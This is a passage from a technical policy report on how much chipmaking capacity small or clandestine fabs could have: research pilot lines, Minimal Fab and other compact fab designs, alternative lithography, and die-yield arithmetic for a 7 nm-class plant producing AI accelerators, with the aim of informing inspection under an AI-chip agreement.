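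The cleanroom is only part of the building. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Microelectronics Laboratory* gives a total of 70,000 square feet, nearly four times the cleanroom area. Albany's newest building, which cost $614 million according to Construction Owners, is about six times the size of its cleanroom. Both buildings include offices and laboratories that a bare production plant could do without.

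Small lines also need a lot of people for what they produce. NY Creates has about one employee for each complete wafer that Albany can start in a month, compared with 0.15 at TSMC's first Arizona phase. Some of those employees teach, manage grants or work at another site, and the comparison leaves out the partners' own staff. Still, Albany's staffing suggests that a plant starting 1,000 wafers a month would need far more than the 150 people implied by TSMC's ratio.

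### Short loops and full flows

A wafer count means little unless one knows how much of the process each wafer goes through. A full flow takes a blank wafer through every step, from the first transistor layer to the last layer of wiring, and produces complete chips. A short loop covers only the part that engineers want to study. To improve one layer of wiring, for example, they can coat a plain wafer with insulator, etch trenches into it, fill them with metal, polish the surface and measure the result. The wafer has no transistors and is scrapped afterwards, but the engineers get an answer in days instead of months and can try many variations while a single full flow is in progress.

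NY Creates says the Albany line can start more than 10,000 full-flow wafers or more than 40,000 short-loop wafers a year, about 830 or 3,300 a month. If both figures are for the same tools, an average short loop takes about a quarter of the work of a full flow. Someone who knew only that a laboratory was starting 3,300 wafers a month would overestimate its capacity for finished wafers by a factor of four, and the laboratory might not be finishing any chips at all.

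Press reports make the distinction even less clear. *Albany chip research center opens after its first wafer runs* (November 2026) described the first use of a High NA EUV scanner, the newest kind, whose wider-angle optics print finer patterns. In those "wafer runs", the scanner exposed the resist on some wafers, but it still had to pass its qualification tests. Tom's Hardware's *Intel surpasses one million High-NA EUV wafers processed* explains that Intel's million includes wafers processed while installing and certifying the machines.

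A research line can also start in the middle of the process. imec's *NanoIC pilot line* offers prototypes with new components built on top of wafers from commercial foundries, or embedded in them. The foundry makes the ordinary transistors and wiring, and imec adds the experimental part. This can produce a complete working chip, but imec could make that chip entirely on its own line only if it also had a reliable process for everything underneath.

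Albany's full-flow figure of 830 wspm is close to the estimate of about 1,000 wspm for a 7 nm-class line with one immersion scanner, but the agreement may be a coincidence. NY Creates doesn't say which process the figure refers to, and a 65 nm wafer needs far fewer steps than a 7 nm one, so Albany's capacity at 7 nm could be well below 830 wspm. On the other hand, its partners use the tools for experiments, and a plant that only made chips would process more wafers with the same tools. The figure still suggests that a complete line with about 300 tools can run at several hundred wafers a month.

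### From one transistor to a processor

A company that can make working transistors may still be far from making working chips, as Rapidus shows. Rapidus (2025) announced in July 2025 that it had begun measuring the electrical characteristics of its first 2 nm transistors, and its chief executive said soon afterwards that they worked. The next milestone was to demonstrate working cells of SRAM, the fast memory built into every processor. Rapidus was due to do this by the summer of 2026 but had not done so by November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources.

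It isn't clear whether the single cells fail or only larger arrays of them, so Tom's Hardware's conclusion that the SRAM yield is zero goes further than the evidence. Rapidus keeps its development work confidential. EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026) reported that the company says it still aims to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028). That is at least four years after groundbreaking.

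An SRAM cell has only six transistors, but they have to match closely. Four of them hold one bit, and the other two connect the cell to the wires that read and write it. If one transistor has a slightly thicker layer of gate material than its neighbour, it switches at a slightly different voltage. This hardly matters in a test transistor, but it can cause a memory cell's bit to be lost or misread. EUV light also leaves occasional random gaps in a pattern. An engineer with a wafer full of test transistors can choose one without a gap to measure, but in a circuit all the parts have to work together.

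If each transistor works with probability *p*, and failures are independent, a circuit of *N* transistors works with probability

*P* = *p*^*N*

*Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reported in June 2026 that imec, ASML and TSMC had made transistors from sheets of material a few atoms thick, and that 94 percent of them worked. That is impressive for a possible successor to silicon, but at that rate a six-transistor memory cell would work 69 percent of the time, and a block of 64 cells, enough to store eight letters of text, would work about once in 20 billion attempts.

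Chipmakers often judge a new process by a test chip with 256 megabits of SRAM, whose cells contain about 1.6 billion transistors. For half of these chips to work without repair, no more than about one transistor in 2.3 billion could fail. Real memories have spare rows that can replace faulty ones, which relaxes the requirement considerably. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's 2 nm process passed 50 percent yield on such a chip in April 2023, 80 percent a year later, and 90 percent in May 2025, about half a year before mass production. Even TSMC, the most experienced chipmaker, needed about two and a half years to get from 50 percent yield on the test chip to mass production.

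A processor is harder to make than memory because it combines many irregular circuits instead of repeating one small pattern, and it needs every layer of wiring to work. An AI processor covers hundreds of square millimetres, so a stray particle is much more likely to land on it than on a small test chip. The newest scanners, called High NA machines, print at most 26 × 16.5 mm (429 mm²) in one exposure, so a larger die needs two exposures that line up exactly.

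Designers also need to know what the process can make and how its transistors will behave. They get this from a design kit, a set of rules and models for laying out a chip. imec added SRAM blocks to its 2 nm kit in October 2025, but it calls this a "pathfinding" kit, which lets researchers try out designs before the process is ready for products. The kit isn't evidence that imec has made the chips. A secret fab would need a kit that matched its own tools, and its engineers could only get the data for it by making and measuring many wafers.

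Of the five, Lincoln Laboratory has the clearest record of complete circuits, though at 90 nm. Albany makes customers' designs at 65 nm. NY Creates also claims a complete process down to 5–7 nm but doesn't say what chips it has made with it. CEA-Leti has results on memory, radio components and parts of its future transistors, but Silicon Semiconductor's *The FAMES payoff begins* still describes "building blocks" for 10 nm. imec and Rapidus have working transistors, and imec also has prototypes. None of the five operators advertises a working processor of several hundred square millimetres at 7 nm or below. Most never tried to make one, so this doesn't show that they couldn't.

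### The help that comes from outside

Albany fits a complete set of advanced tools into about 10,000 m² of cleanroom and can run several hundred wafers a month. A government with enough money could probably install the same tools at a secret site. But pilot lines like this depend heavily on companies that would not be part of a secret project, or whose involvement would make it much harder to keep secret.

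When a deposition tool malfunctions at Albany, someone from the company that built it may be working in the same complex. ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, IBM and Micron all take part in Albany's High NA project, and private companies are putting up $9 billion of its $10 billion. WAMC's *NY Creates unveils latest in chips manufacturing efforts* (2026) reports that the new centre could bring 200 to 400 researchers to the site, with suppliers working beside them. SCREEN, a Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment, has opened a research centre inside the complex (Hornbeck, 2026, *SCREEN opens first US semiconductor R&D centre at Albany NanoTech*).

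Rapidus depends on other companies for its manufacturing process, chiefly IBM, whose chip researchers work at Albany. Xataka's *Rapidus necesita convencer a los clientes de TSMC* credits its quick start to IBM, which agreed in December 2022 to share its 2 nm technology, and to ASML, which supplies scanners and technical support. The 22 months from groundbreaking to a working transistor therefore show how fast a company can copy a process with its inventors' help, and inventing that process took much longer.

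Despite open access to the best tools, a borrowed recipe and billions of dollars, Rapidus reportedly still had no working memory cells 38 months after groundbreaking. It was also still struggling with dust in its cleanroom. This suggests that a secret fab would be hard to start quickly, but a 7 nm-class plant wouldn't necessarily take as long. Rapidus is trying to make a newer and much more difficult kind of transistor, with thin sheets of silicon stacked inside the gate, and it had never run a fab before.

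Masks probably come from outside too, since neither imec nor NY Creates includes a mask shop in its published list of facilities. Making masks takes a writer to draw the pattern, special glass blanks, inspection and cleaning machines, and pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off a finished mask. A research line can instead order a few masks at a time from a commercial supplier.

Partner fabs do the work that a research line can't or doesn't want to do. imec gets finished wafers from foundries. FAMES has more than 40 industrial partners, including the chipmakers STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries, according to the European Commission. Soitec, which makes the special wafers that FD-SOI requires, is also a partner. SkyWater Technology's *MPW Shuttles for Early Access Partners to begin Q4 of 2020* (2020) announced that Lincoln Laboratory had licensed its 90 nm process to a commercial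 foundry for production. Rapidus is instead adding packaging and chip analysis near its own line, according to Wang's *Rapidus expands Hokkaido chip hub with packaging and analysis* (2026). Analysis here means taking failed chips apart to find out what went wrong, which a plant with poor yield would do constantly.

### What is left of the argument

Without that help, the strongest case is for a small fab that uses an older process. Lincoln Laboratory makes complete circuits on a government site, with about a hundred tools in a cleanroom smaller than a quarter of a football pitch. It still buys its machines and materials on the open market. Its process is several generations too old to make a competitive AI chip, so it shows that a very small complete fab is possible but not that one would be useful.

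The difficulty of building a 7 nm-class plant depends largely on which state is building it. A newcomer would have to replace the toolmakers' engineers, the borrowed recipe, the mask shop and the partner fabs all at once. Rapidus has all of these and is still finding it hard, so the existence of pilot lines is very weak evidence that a newcomer could succeed. A state that already makes 7 nm-class chips could provide most of this help domestically, except perhaps the servicing of foreign scanners. But the people and materials would have to come from declared plants, which inspectors would watch under an agreement like the If Anyone Builds It draft.

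Pilot lines may also make small-scale production look harder than it is. Their engineers' job is to keep changing the process, and several partners compete for the same tools. A plant that made only one chip could keep its recipe fixed and use every wafer to find out why dies were failing. It would still have few wafers to learn from, but it would learn more about a single product than Albany tries to.

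Research lines also matter to inspectors because some could make chips in quantity. Albany has capacity for 10,000 complete wafers a year, even if nobody thinks of it as a factory. A government could switch a line of that size to production without a new building, which is a good reason to register such lines and check what they make. Article VI of the If Anyone Builds It draft covers plants that might be making AI chips, so it could probably be read to include research lines.

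All five lines use the same kind of full-sized equipment as commercial fabs, so they can't show whether a plant designed around smaller machines and wafers would need less space, fewer people or less outside help.

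## Minimal Fab and other small-plant designs

The best-developed small chip plant is Minimal Fab, a Japanese production system built from chest-high machines about 30 cm wide. A full set would fit in a living room, which makes it an obvious design to consider for a secret chip plant. It can't make anything close to an AI chip, for reasons that also help in judging newer designs.

### A fab without a cleanroom

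Shiro Hara, a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), told the Russian trade journal Nanoindustry that factory costs were the main reason new devices got stuck between the laboratory and production. In the 1990s he had worked out a way to move wafers between machines in sealed containers, so that only the containers and the insides of the machines had to be clean. AIST gave him 300 million yen in 2004 to build a production system around the idea.

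*Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product* (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016) lists the design's three main features: half-inch (12.5 mm) wafers, tools that are all 294 mm wide, 450 mm deep and 1,440 mm high, and no cleanroom. Hara told Nanoindustry that 25 machines are enough to make transistors and that about 50 make up a general-purpose commercial set. Fifty machines cover 6.6 m² of floor, not counting the space to walk between them. By comparison, Lincoln Laboratory's line has up to 17 m² of cleanroom for each ordinary tool.

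An operator carries one wafer at a time in a sealed box called a shuttle and docks it on the front of the next machine. According to conference papers from Hara's team in the Japan Society of Applied Physics' *Si系プロセス・Si系薄膜・MEMS・装置技術* (2024), a rubber ring seals the joint and leaves a gap of only a few cubic centimetres. The machine pumps out that gap in seconds, then moves the wafer through a second small chamber into the processing chamber. Loading takes 15 to 30 seconds on the machine that deposits metal films. In *A MOSFET Fabrication Using a Maskless Lithography System in Clean-Localized Environment*, Khumpuang and Hara (2015) measured the particles in each part of this system and found it as clean as a very good cleanroom.

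The exposure tool works like a digital projector. A chip covered in tiny tilting mirrors reflects light onto the resist wherever the design requires it, and the tool scans the image across the wafer. This avoids the cost and delay of making masks, and an engineer can change the circuit by editing a file.

Tools for small wafers also use little power and small amounts of supplies. *Development of Thermal Processing Tool for Minimal Fab* (Suzuki, 2017) describes a furnace from the Japanese company Koyo Thermo Systems. Its heater draws at most 500 watts, and a one-litre bottle of oxygen lasts 72 hours. The standard limits each tool to 1 kVA, so fifty tools would draw at most about 50 kilowatts. The tools also need nitrogen, compressed air and an exhaust system, but their water and liquid chemicals come in exchangeable containers.

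AIST's *Minimal Fab* sets a target of one minute of processing per tool. At that speed, a thousand-step process would take 17 hours instead of about three months. The furnace takes much longer than a minute. In Suzuki's example, growing an oxide layer takes an hour, including only ten minutes for loading, unloading and other overhead. That overhead takes roughly ten times as long in an ordinary furnace, but an ordinary furnace heats dozens of wafers together.

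### What the money buys

Suzuki compares an investment of 500 million yen for Minimal Fab with 500 billion yen for a large fab. AIST more cautiously claims that Minimal Fab cuts the cost to between a hundredth and a thousandth of the usual amount. Yokogawa, the engineering company that sells the system, quotes a few hundred million to several billion yen in *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production*. SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020) gave a starting price of $5.8 million. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan puts the cost at $0.1–1 million, which looks too low compared with Yokogawa's figures.

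These savings lower the price of building a fab but not the price of the silicon it makes. A line that finished one half-inch wafer every minute would make 43,200 a month. A 300 mm wafer has (300 ÷ 12.5)² = 576 times the area, so that output equals 75 wspm of 300 mm wafers. This holds only if each wafer visits each tool once. If the process has ten exposures and the line has one exposure tool, the limit falls to 7.5 wspm. A single furnace that needs an hour per wafer lowers it to 1.25 wspm, even if each wafer goes through only once. The line therefore costs a thousandth as much as a 20,000 wspm fab but produces far less than a thousandth as much.

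That can still be a good deal for someone who needs very few chips. Suzuki cites an estimate that Minimal Fab can make a run of 10,000 chips at an eighth of a large fab's cost per unit of area. Hara found in his market research that a fifth of American chip factories process no more than 100 wafers a year, and he saw them as natural customers.

It is unclear how many customers have bought Minimal Fab. Yokogawa's product page describes prototyping, training and the installation of whole lines, but gives no sales figures. Nanoindustry reported that a Russian university and a development corporation signed a cooperation agreement with Yokogawa and a Japanese trading company at the end of 2016. More recently, Shen reported in *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent* that the Japanese government had decided to revive half-inch wafer technology for teaching. The system probably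 hasn't sold well for production if the government had to revive it for teaching.

### What Minimal Fab has made

Hara's team made a tiny silicon beam in 2012, a working transistor in 2013 and a CMOS chip in 2015. (CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, combines two complementary types of transistor.) Early devices relied on ordinary fabs for some of the work. Khumpuang and Hara made transistors with gates 1 µm (1,000 nm) long, but used the small machines only to coat, expose and develop the resist, and conventional equipment for the rest. Frost & Sullivan also describes plants that sent wafers out for deposition because the small deposition tools weren't ready.

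By 2024 the team could do every step on its own machines, according to JSAP. The team had also verified circuits of about 1,000 logic gates and had released a design kit in 2023. Yokogawa made a circuit for Japan's space agency in 2021 and reported that all of its roughly 1,000 transistors worked after packaging. A spacecraft that needs a handful of custom circuits might use such chips.

Frost & Sullivan reports a smallest dimension of 0.8 µm, but says the mirror-based exposure tool typically manages only about 5 µm. In JSAP's *Si系プロセス・Si系薄膜・MEMS・装置技術* (2025), the team describes test transistors with gates 10 µm long and reports that all 16 on the wafer worked.

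In the 2024 papers, the team made five wafers of simple transistors one after another in 202.4 hours, or about 40 hours each. Taking five wafers through each step together took 284.6 hours. The team concluded that faster processing makes wafers more alike, but the slower set varied less from wafer to wafer, so the experiment is poor support for that conclusion. At 40 hours each, a line that finishes one wafer before starting the next makes about 18 a month, equal in area to 3 percent of one 300 mm wafer. A production line would make more because it would start each wafer before finishing the last.

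### Too little silicon, and lines too wide

A half-inch wafer has an area of π × 6.25² ≈ 123 mm². The processor die in an Nvidia H100 is about 814 mm², more than six and a half times as large. The largest square that fits inside the wafer has sides of 12.5 ÷ √2 ≈ 8.8 mm and an area of 78 mm². If the outermost millimetre of the wafer is unusable, the area falls to 55 mm².

Designers could get around the wafer's small size by splitting the processor into smaller dies and joining them in one package. Eleven dies of 78 mm² have slightly more area than one H100. Smaller dies also waste less silicon, because a speck of dust ruins 78 mm² instead of 814 mm². But the links between dies take up space and use power, and the packaging is harder. The wafer's size is therefore a serious problem, but it wouldn't rule out an AI chip by itself.

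Minimal Fab's line width rules it out for making AI chips. An immersion scanner prints features down to 38 nm in one exposure. Features of 1 µm are 26 times as wide, so only about 1/700 as many fit in the same area. Multiple patterning widens the gap further.

Intel's 486 processor of 1989 shows roughly what a good 1 µm process could do. It had about 1.2 million transistors on roughly 170 mm² of silicon, while an H100 has about 80 billion. At the 486's density, a 78 mm² die would hold some 550,000 transistors, so matching the H100's transistor count would take about 145,000 dies. The early 486s also ran at only 25 to 50 MHz, against well over 1,000 MHz for an H100. Allowing for the difference in clock speed, it would take several million dies, each on its own wafer, to match one H100. That is far too many to join together, and their total area would be around that of 10,000 ordinary 300 mm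 wafers.

Power consumption would be just as bad. Yokogawa's circuit worked at between 1.7 and 3 volts. Modern processors use less than 1 volt, and the energy of each switching operation rises with the square of the voltage. The larger transistors and longer wires would increase that energy much further.

A sharper exposure tool wouldn't be enough to close this gap. JSAP's papers describe several other problems:

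- The standard process adds dopants (the atoms that make silicon conduct) by heating a coating until they soak in. They also spread sideways, which limits how short a gate can be. The team has built a small ion implanter to avoid this, but in the 2024 tests its dose varied by 10 to 13 percent across a wafer.
- The process has no polishing step, and metal wires have broken where they cross steps about 250 nm high. An experimental method reduced one such step from 170 nm to 60 nm. An advanced processor needs many layers of wiring, each on a nearly flat surface.
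- In a 2025 cleaning test with only a millilitre of liquid, the front of the wafer still had 36 particles of at least 0.15 µm. A 78 mm² die would have about 23 of them. A 10 µm transistor can survive many particles of that size, while a 7 nm-class circuit could fail because of much smaller ones.

InchFab, which grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a similar approach with wafers about an inch across, mainly for sensors and tiny mechanical devices. An inch-wide wafer has four times the area of Hara's, but the largest square die it can hold is about 320 mm², less than half the area of an H100.

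### A smaller building, or a different toolmaker

Nanotronics, an American company, has shrunk the building instead of the wafer. Harper's *Nanotronics promises modular, shippable chip fab facilities powered by Nvidia GPUs* describes the company's CubeFab, a plant in sections that fit on a lorry. One unit covers 1,715 m² and has two cleanrooms of 172 m² each. Four units around a central service building cover 7,510 m², a little under two acres. Harper also gives a figure of ten acres, which can't be the same area. The plant is designed to make power switches, which control current in electric cars and data centres. Harper says it won't make processors.

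CubeFab makes construction quicker and more standard, but it does little to reduce the minimum technical requirements for making AI chips. Research lines use 17 to 43 m² of cleanroom per tool. At that density, one CubeFab unit has room for 8 to 20 ordinary tools and four units have room for 32 to 80, fewer than the hundred or so kinds of tool that an advanced process needs. One unit also needs 2.7 megawatts, more than fifty times the maximum power draw of a full Minimal Fab set.

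Atomic Semi has a more ambitious plan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*, the company, which renamed itself Fab2 in 2026, intends to mass-produce small fabs that turn out prototypes in hours. It designs every tool itself, down to the pumps and valves. Jim Keller, a well-known chip designer, founded the company with Sam Zeloof, who had made chips in his parents' garage as a teenager. The garage chips had more than 1,000 transistors, according to Clarke's *Garage chipmaker forms startup with processor veteran*. The Tom's Hardware article reports that Zeloof reached features of about 300 nm.

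Fab2's plans are much larger than anything in the public record. Tom's Hardware lists a 120,000-square-foot headquarters in Austin, Texas, and a 30,000-square-foot factory in nearby Lockhart. *前科技高管晶片新創遷總部 奧斯汀成美半導體新據點* (2026), on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, cites the *Austin American-Statesman* in reporting that Texas records show no such headquarters, only a $3.9 million conversion of a much smaller warehouse. The conversion has two phases totalling about 13,600 square feet, and the second is due to finish in February 2027. A spokesman for Austin's economic development office knew nothing of the larger site, and Lockhart's economic development director said Fab2 had no plant there.

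Perhaps the company described sites it hoped to have, or local officials may have missed something, which would be a warning to anyone who relies on planning records to find a fab. The job site Simplify reports that Fab2 raised $500 million in September 2026 but had not disclosed any yields, revenue or number of fabs shipped. The best result on record is still a chip made in a garage, though investors take the plan seriously if the funding report is right.

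### Writing with electrons

Fab2 draws its patterns with a beam of electrons. Electron beams can make very fine lines without a mask or a large lens, and laboratories have used them for decades. A small plant could in principle use one in place of an EUV scanner. The difficulty is speed, because the beam has to deliver a certain electric charge to every part of the resist that it exposes:

time per layer = dose × area × coverage ÷ current

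A typical dose is 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre (µC/cm²). A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm², and the beam might have to expose half of it. With a total current of 1 microamp (µA), one layer takes 30 × 707 × 0.5 ÷ 1 ≈ 10,600 seconds, or about 2.9 hours. An immersion scanner exposes a wafer in about 13 seconds.

According to ASML, nine EUV exposures can replace 34 immersion exposures at 7 nm, and an electron-beam writer with similar resolution could presumably do the same. The writer could draw only those nine layers and leave the other 46 to an ordinary scanner, or it could draw all 55. The table shows one writer's monthly output in each case, assuming it is productive 60 percent of the time.

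| Total beam current | Time per layer | Wspm, nine finest layers | Wspm, all 55 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µA | 2.9 hours | 16 | 3 |
| 10 µA | 18 minutes | 160 | 27 |
| 100 µA | 1.8 minutes | 1,600 | 270 |

Even the first row may be optimistic, because it leaves out the time needed to move and align the wafer. Multi-beam mask writers, which split the current among many beams, take about 10 hours to draw a mask pattern of up to roughly 137 cm². At that rate, a wafer layer would take more than 50 hours. The comparison is rough because masks need higher doses and greater precision, but it suggests that real machines are much slower than the formula implies.

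Raising the current is hard because electrons repel each other and blur the pattern. Spreading the current over more beams helps, but the machine must then switch them all correctly. Writing a wafer layer in 2.9 hours with pixels 5 nm wide requires handling about 270 billion pixels a second, and using ten times the current to write ten times faster would raise that rate tenfold.

A more sensitive resist would need a smaller dose, but the number of electrons hitting each spot would then vary proportionally more by chance. A dose of 30 µC/cm² is fewer than two electrons per square nanometre, so a spot 10 nm square gets about 190, give or take 14. With a quarter of the dose, the random variation doubles from about 7 to 15 percent, and more of the smallest features come out wrong.

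Smaller wafers don't help either, because the writing time depends on the total area of silicon. Writing directly on the wafer does suit very short runs, because it saves making masks. A multi-beam writer takes 340 hours to draw the 34 immersion masks, at 10 hours each. In that time, a 1 µA wafer writer could draw the nine finest layers on about 13 wafers. For longer runs, a plant with a good immersion scanner is better off with masks.

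Commercial multi-beam mask writers are improving. PR Times' *Received Excellence Award at 'Semiconductor of the Year 2026'* (2026) describes a prize for NuFlare's MBM-4000, which writes masks for the coming 1.4 nm generation. The machine would help a secret plant make its own masks, but it doesn't write on wafers.

### Stamps and X-rays

Canon's nanoimprint machine puts droplets of liquid resist on the wafer, presses a patterned transparent template into them, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the template off. Canon put the machine on sale in October 2023 with a claimed line width of 14 nm and delivered one to a research consortium in Texas in 2024. Stamping is much faster than writing the pattern with an electron beam, and it doesn't need an EUV light source.

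The template touches the wafer, so a trapped particle can damage the template, which then prints the same flaw on every later die. This is less of a problem for memory chips, which have spare cells, than for processors. The template also carries the pattern at its final size, whereas an ordinary mask carries it at four times that size, so making a template takes a very precise electron-beam writer. With nanoimprint, a plant could do without a scanner for some layers, but it would still need the machines for etching, deposition, polishing and other steps.

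Substrate, an American start-up, hopes to replace EUV with X-rays, which have shorter wavelengths. According to the investment research site Sacra, an accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them between alternating magnets. The magnets make the electrons wiggle, which produces the X-rays. SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* explains that chipmakers gave up on X-rays earlier because almost nothing bends or reflects them, and because a bright, steady source usually requires a massive accelerator.

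Substrate says it has printed an irregular array of contacts 12 nm wide and connections spaced 30 nm apart, centre to centre, as Bits&Chips' *US startup Substrate raises 100M to take on ASML and TSMC* reports. If so, it can print in one exposure some features that an immersion scanner needs several exposures to make. The company also claims that every layer at 2 nm would need only one exposure. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators* reports that the company promises a cost one-tenth that of EUV.

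The evidence for all this comes from the company. heise's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* reports two published microscope images and a team of about 50, but no disclosed wavelength or concrete timeline. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, mocked the excited press coverage of a firm with no product for sale, and Bloomberg Government's *Thiel-Backed Chip Startup Is Seeking to Crack ASML Dominance* (2025) said it faced long odds. Others are pursuing accelerators too. The trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor's *Issue III 2026* (2026) features TAU Systems' proposal for a new light source, though this is also a company's pitch.

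Images of a pattern in resist don't show how many wafers the machine exposes in an hour, how often features are missing, or how well one layer lines up with the next. Even if the machine were a complete success, the plant wouldn't be physically small, because the accelerator is tens of metres long, according to Sacra. The machine would mainly help a small 7 nm-class plant by reducing the number of steps, much as EUV does, without the plant having to buy from ASML.

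### What would lower the technical floor

None of these lithography machines alone would make the smallest possible plant much smaller, since only about a tenth of the kinds of tool in a 7 nm-class process are for lithography. A 10 µA wafer writer would matter most to a state that can't get EUV scanners. The writer could print the finest layers of about 160 wafers a month, with less etching and deposition than multiple patterning needs. The plant would still need an immersion scanner for the other layers, and without one its output would fall to about 27 wafers a month.

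A complete set of compact tools that worked at fine dimensions would make a much bigger difference, because it would reduce floor space, power and building work together. If one company made all the tools, as Fab2 intends to, a buyer could also avoid the five large suppliers that dominate the equipment market, and inspectors who watched only those suppliers would miss the sale. An agreement on AI chips should therefore provide for registering companies that sell whole small fabs, and their customers, before the fabs are good enough to make AI chips.

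Such a set is still far from being able to make AI chips. Zeloof's 300 nm features are about eight times as wide as an immersion scanner's finest, and his chips had little more than a thousand transistors, whereas AI chips have billions. For a new lithography machine, the first convincing evidence of progress would be two layers aligned to within about 2 nm across a whole wafer, measured by someone outside the company, along with a speed in wafers per hour. For a small fab, it would be a working memory array of several megabits at 28 nm-class dimensions, made entirely on the small tools, from blank wafer to finished wiring. The maker would also have to publish the yield over many wafers, since one good chip could be luck.

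## From wafers to working accelerators

The computing power a plant can produce depends on how many dies fit on a wafer, how many of those work and how fast the finished chips are. Recent evidence from China suggests that a 7 nm-class plant starting 1,000 wafers a month could make processors with the combined performance of roughly 70,000 H100s a year, though half or double that is quite possible. Those processors would also need about a million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and making that much memory takes a bigger plant than making the processors.

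### Counting good dies

A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

dies per wafer ≈ π(*d*/2)² ÷ *S* − π*d* ÷ √(2*S*)

where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. The second subtracts the dies that the round edge cuts through, by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. For a 300 mm wafer and the H100's 814 mm² die, the terms come to 86.8 and 23.4, which leaves 63 whole dies.

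The simplest model of yield is

*Y* = exp(−*S* × *D*)

where *D* is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. *S* × *D* is then the average number of defects on a die, and if defects land at random, *Y* is the chance that a die has none. The table applies both formulas to the H100 and to the processor dies of two Chinese accelerators, Huawei's Ascend 910C and Ascend 950, using approximate die areas from Epoch AI.

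| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield at 0.1 defects/cm² | At 0.2 | At 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 143 | 67% | 45% | 30% |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 80 | 51% | 26% | 14% |
| Nvidia H100 | 814 mm² | 63 | 44% | 20% | 9% |

Large dies have low yields on an immature process. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor. If 70 percent of those dies worked, the defect density would be about 0.26 per cm², and at that density only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would work.

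The model probably underestimates yield for large dies, because real defects tend to cluster, and several defects on one die do no more harm than one. But it also overestimates yield by leaving out mistakes that ruin a whole wafer, such as a badly aligned layer, and a new plant would make many of these.

Chip designers can also rescue many faulty dies. Most of an AI processor is copies of the same core, a small unit that does arithmetic. If tests find a defect in one core, the maker can permanently disconnect it and use the rest of the chip. The H100's design has 144 of these units, and Nvidia sells the fastest version with 132 active, so a die with twelve faulty cores can still be used.

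If cores cover a share *c* of the die, and the chip can lose up to two of them, the yield becomes roughly

*Y* = exp(−*SD*) × (1 + *cSD* + (*cSD*)² ÷ 2)

The terms in the second bracket stand for dies with no defects, one defect and two defects in the cores. With cores on 60 percent of an 814 mm² die, accepting dies with up to two core defects raises the yield from 44 to 71 percent at 0.1 defects/cm², and from 9 to 31 percent at 0.3. Defects in parts that have no spare, such as the circuits that connect to memory, still make the chip unusable. Each missing core makes the chip slightly slower, which makers allow for when they set a product's specification.

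### A 7 nm-class plant at three sizes

Ascend chips are the best guide to what a plant without EUV could make. Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, designs them, and SMIC makes them on 7 nm-class processes. SMIC's latest version uses heavy multiple patterning to match the density of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, according to Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*. Earlier versions were probably less dense. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reports that the SMIC-made Ascend 910B die is considerably larger than that of an older Ascend made by TSMC.

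Each 910C contains two 665 mm² dies, and a wafer has room for 80 such dies. The share that works is much less certain. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) write that SMIC's 7 nm yields are reportedly below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC, and warn that yield varies with the design. Epoch AI's phone-chip example implies a yield of 18 percent for a 665 mm² die, but that figure is based on an assumed 70 percent yield for the phone chip.

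Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity, which they put at 45,000 wspm at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. If they mean a million dies a year, at least 17 to 23 percent of the dies must work. A yield of 30 percent is therefore a reasonable guess for an experienced maker, but it would be optimistic for a new plant's first year. That yield presumably includes dies made usable by disabling cores.

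Blablová and Rahman cite a test by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60 percent of an H100's speed, or 0.3 H100e per die. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher figure based on the chip's specifications, counting 650,000 chips as 499,000 H100e, or 0.77 per chip and 0.38 per die. The measured figure is better for judging usefulness, but the tested chip may have been better made than SMIC's. Many 910C dies came from TSMC, which made almost three million Ascend dies for Huawei in breach of US export controls.

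With these inputs, a plant of 1,000 wspm makes

1,000 × 12 × 80 × 0.30 × 0.3 ≈ 86,000 H100e a year

before packaging. Packaging loses some of that. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of packages work, and each failure wastes two good dies and the memory beside them.

| Per year | 100 wspm | 1,000 wspm | 5,000 wspm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working dies | 28,800 | 288,000 | 1.44 million |
| H100e before packaging losses | 8,600 | 86,000 | 432,000 |
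| Finished accelerators | 11,500 | 115,000 | 576,000 |
| H100e after packaging losses | 6,900 | 69,000 | 346,000 |
| HBM stacks used | 115,000 | 1.15 million | 5.76 million |

The memory figures assume eight stacks per package, since the 910C has 128 GB of memory and Huawei's stockpiled stacks hold 16 GB each.

The largest plant in the table would come close to one of Huawei's production targets. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. The match is encouraging, but the report gives no wafer count, so it can't confirm the yield.

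### Which input matters most

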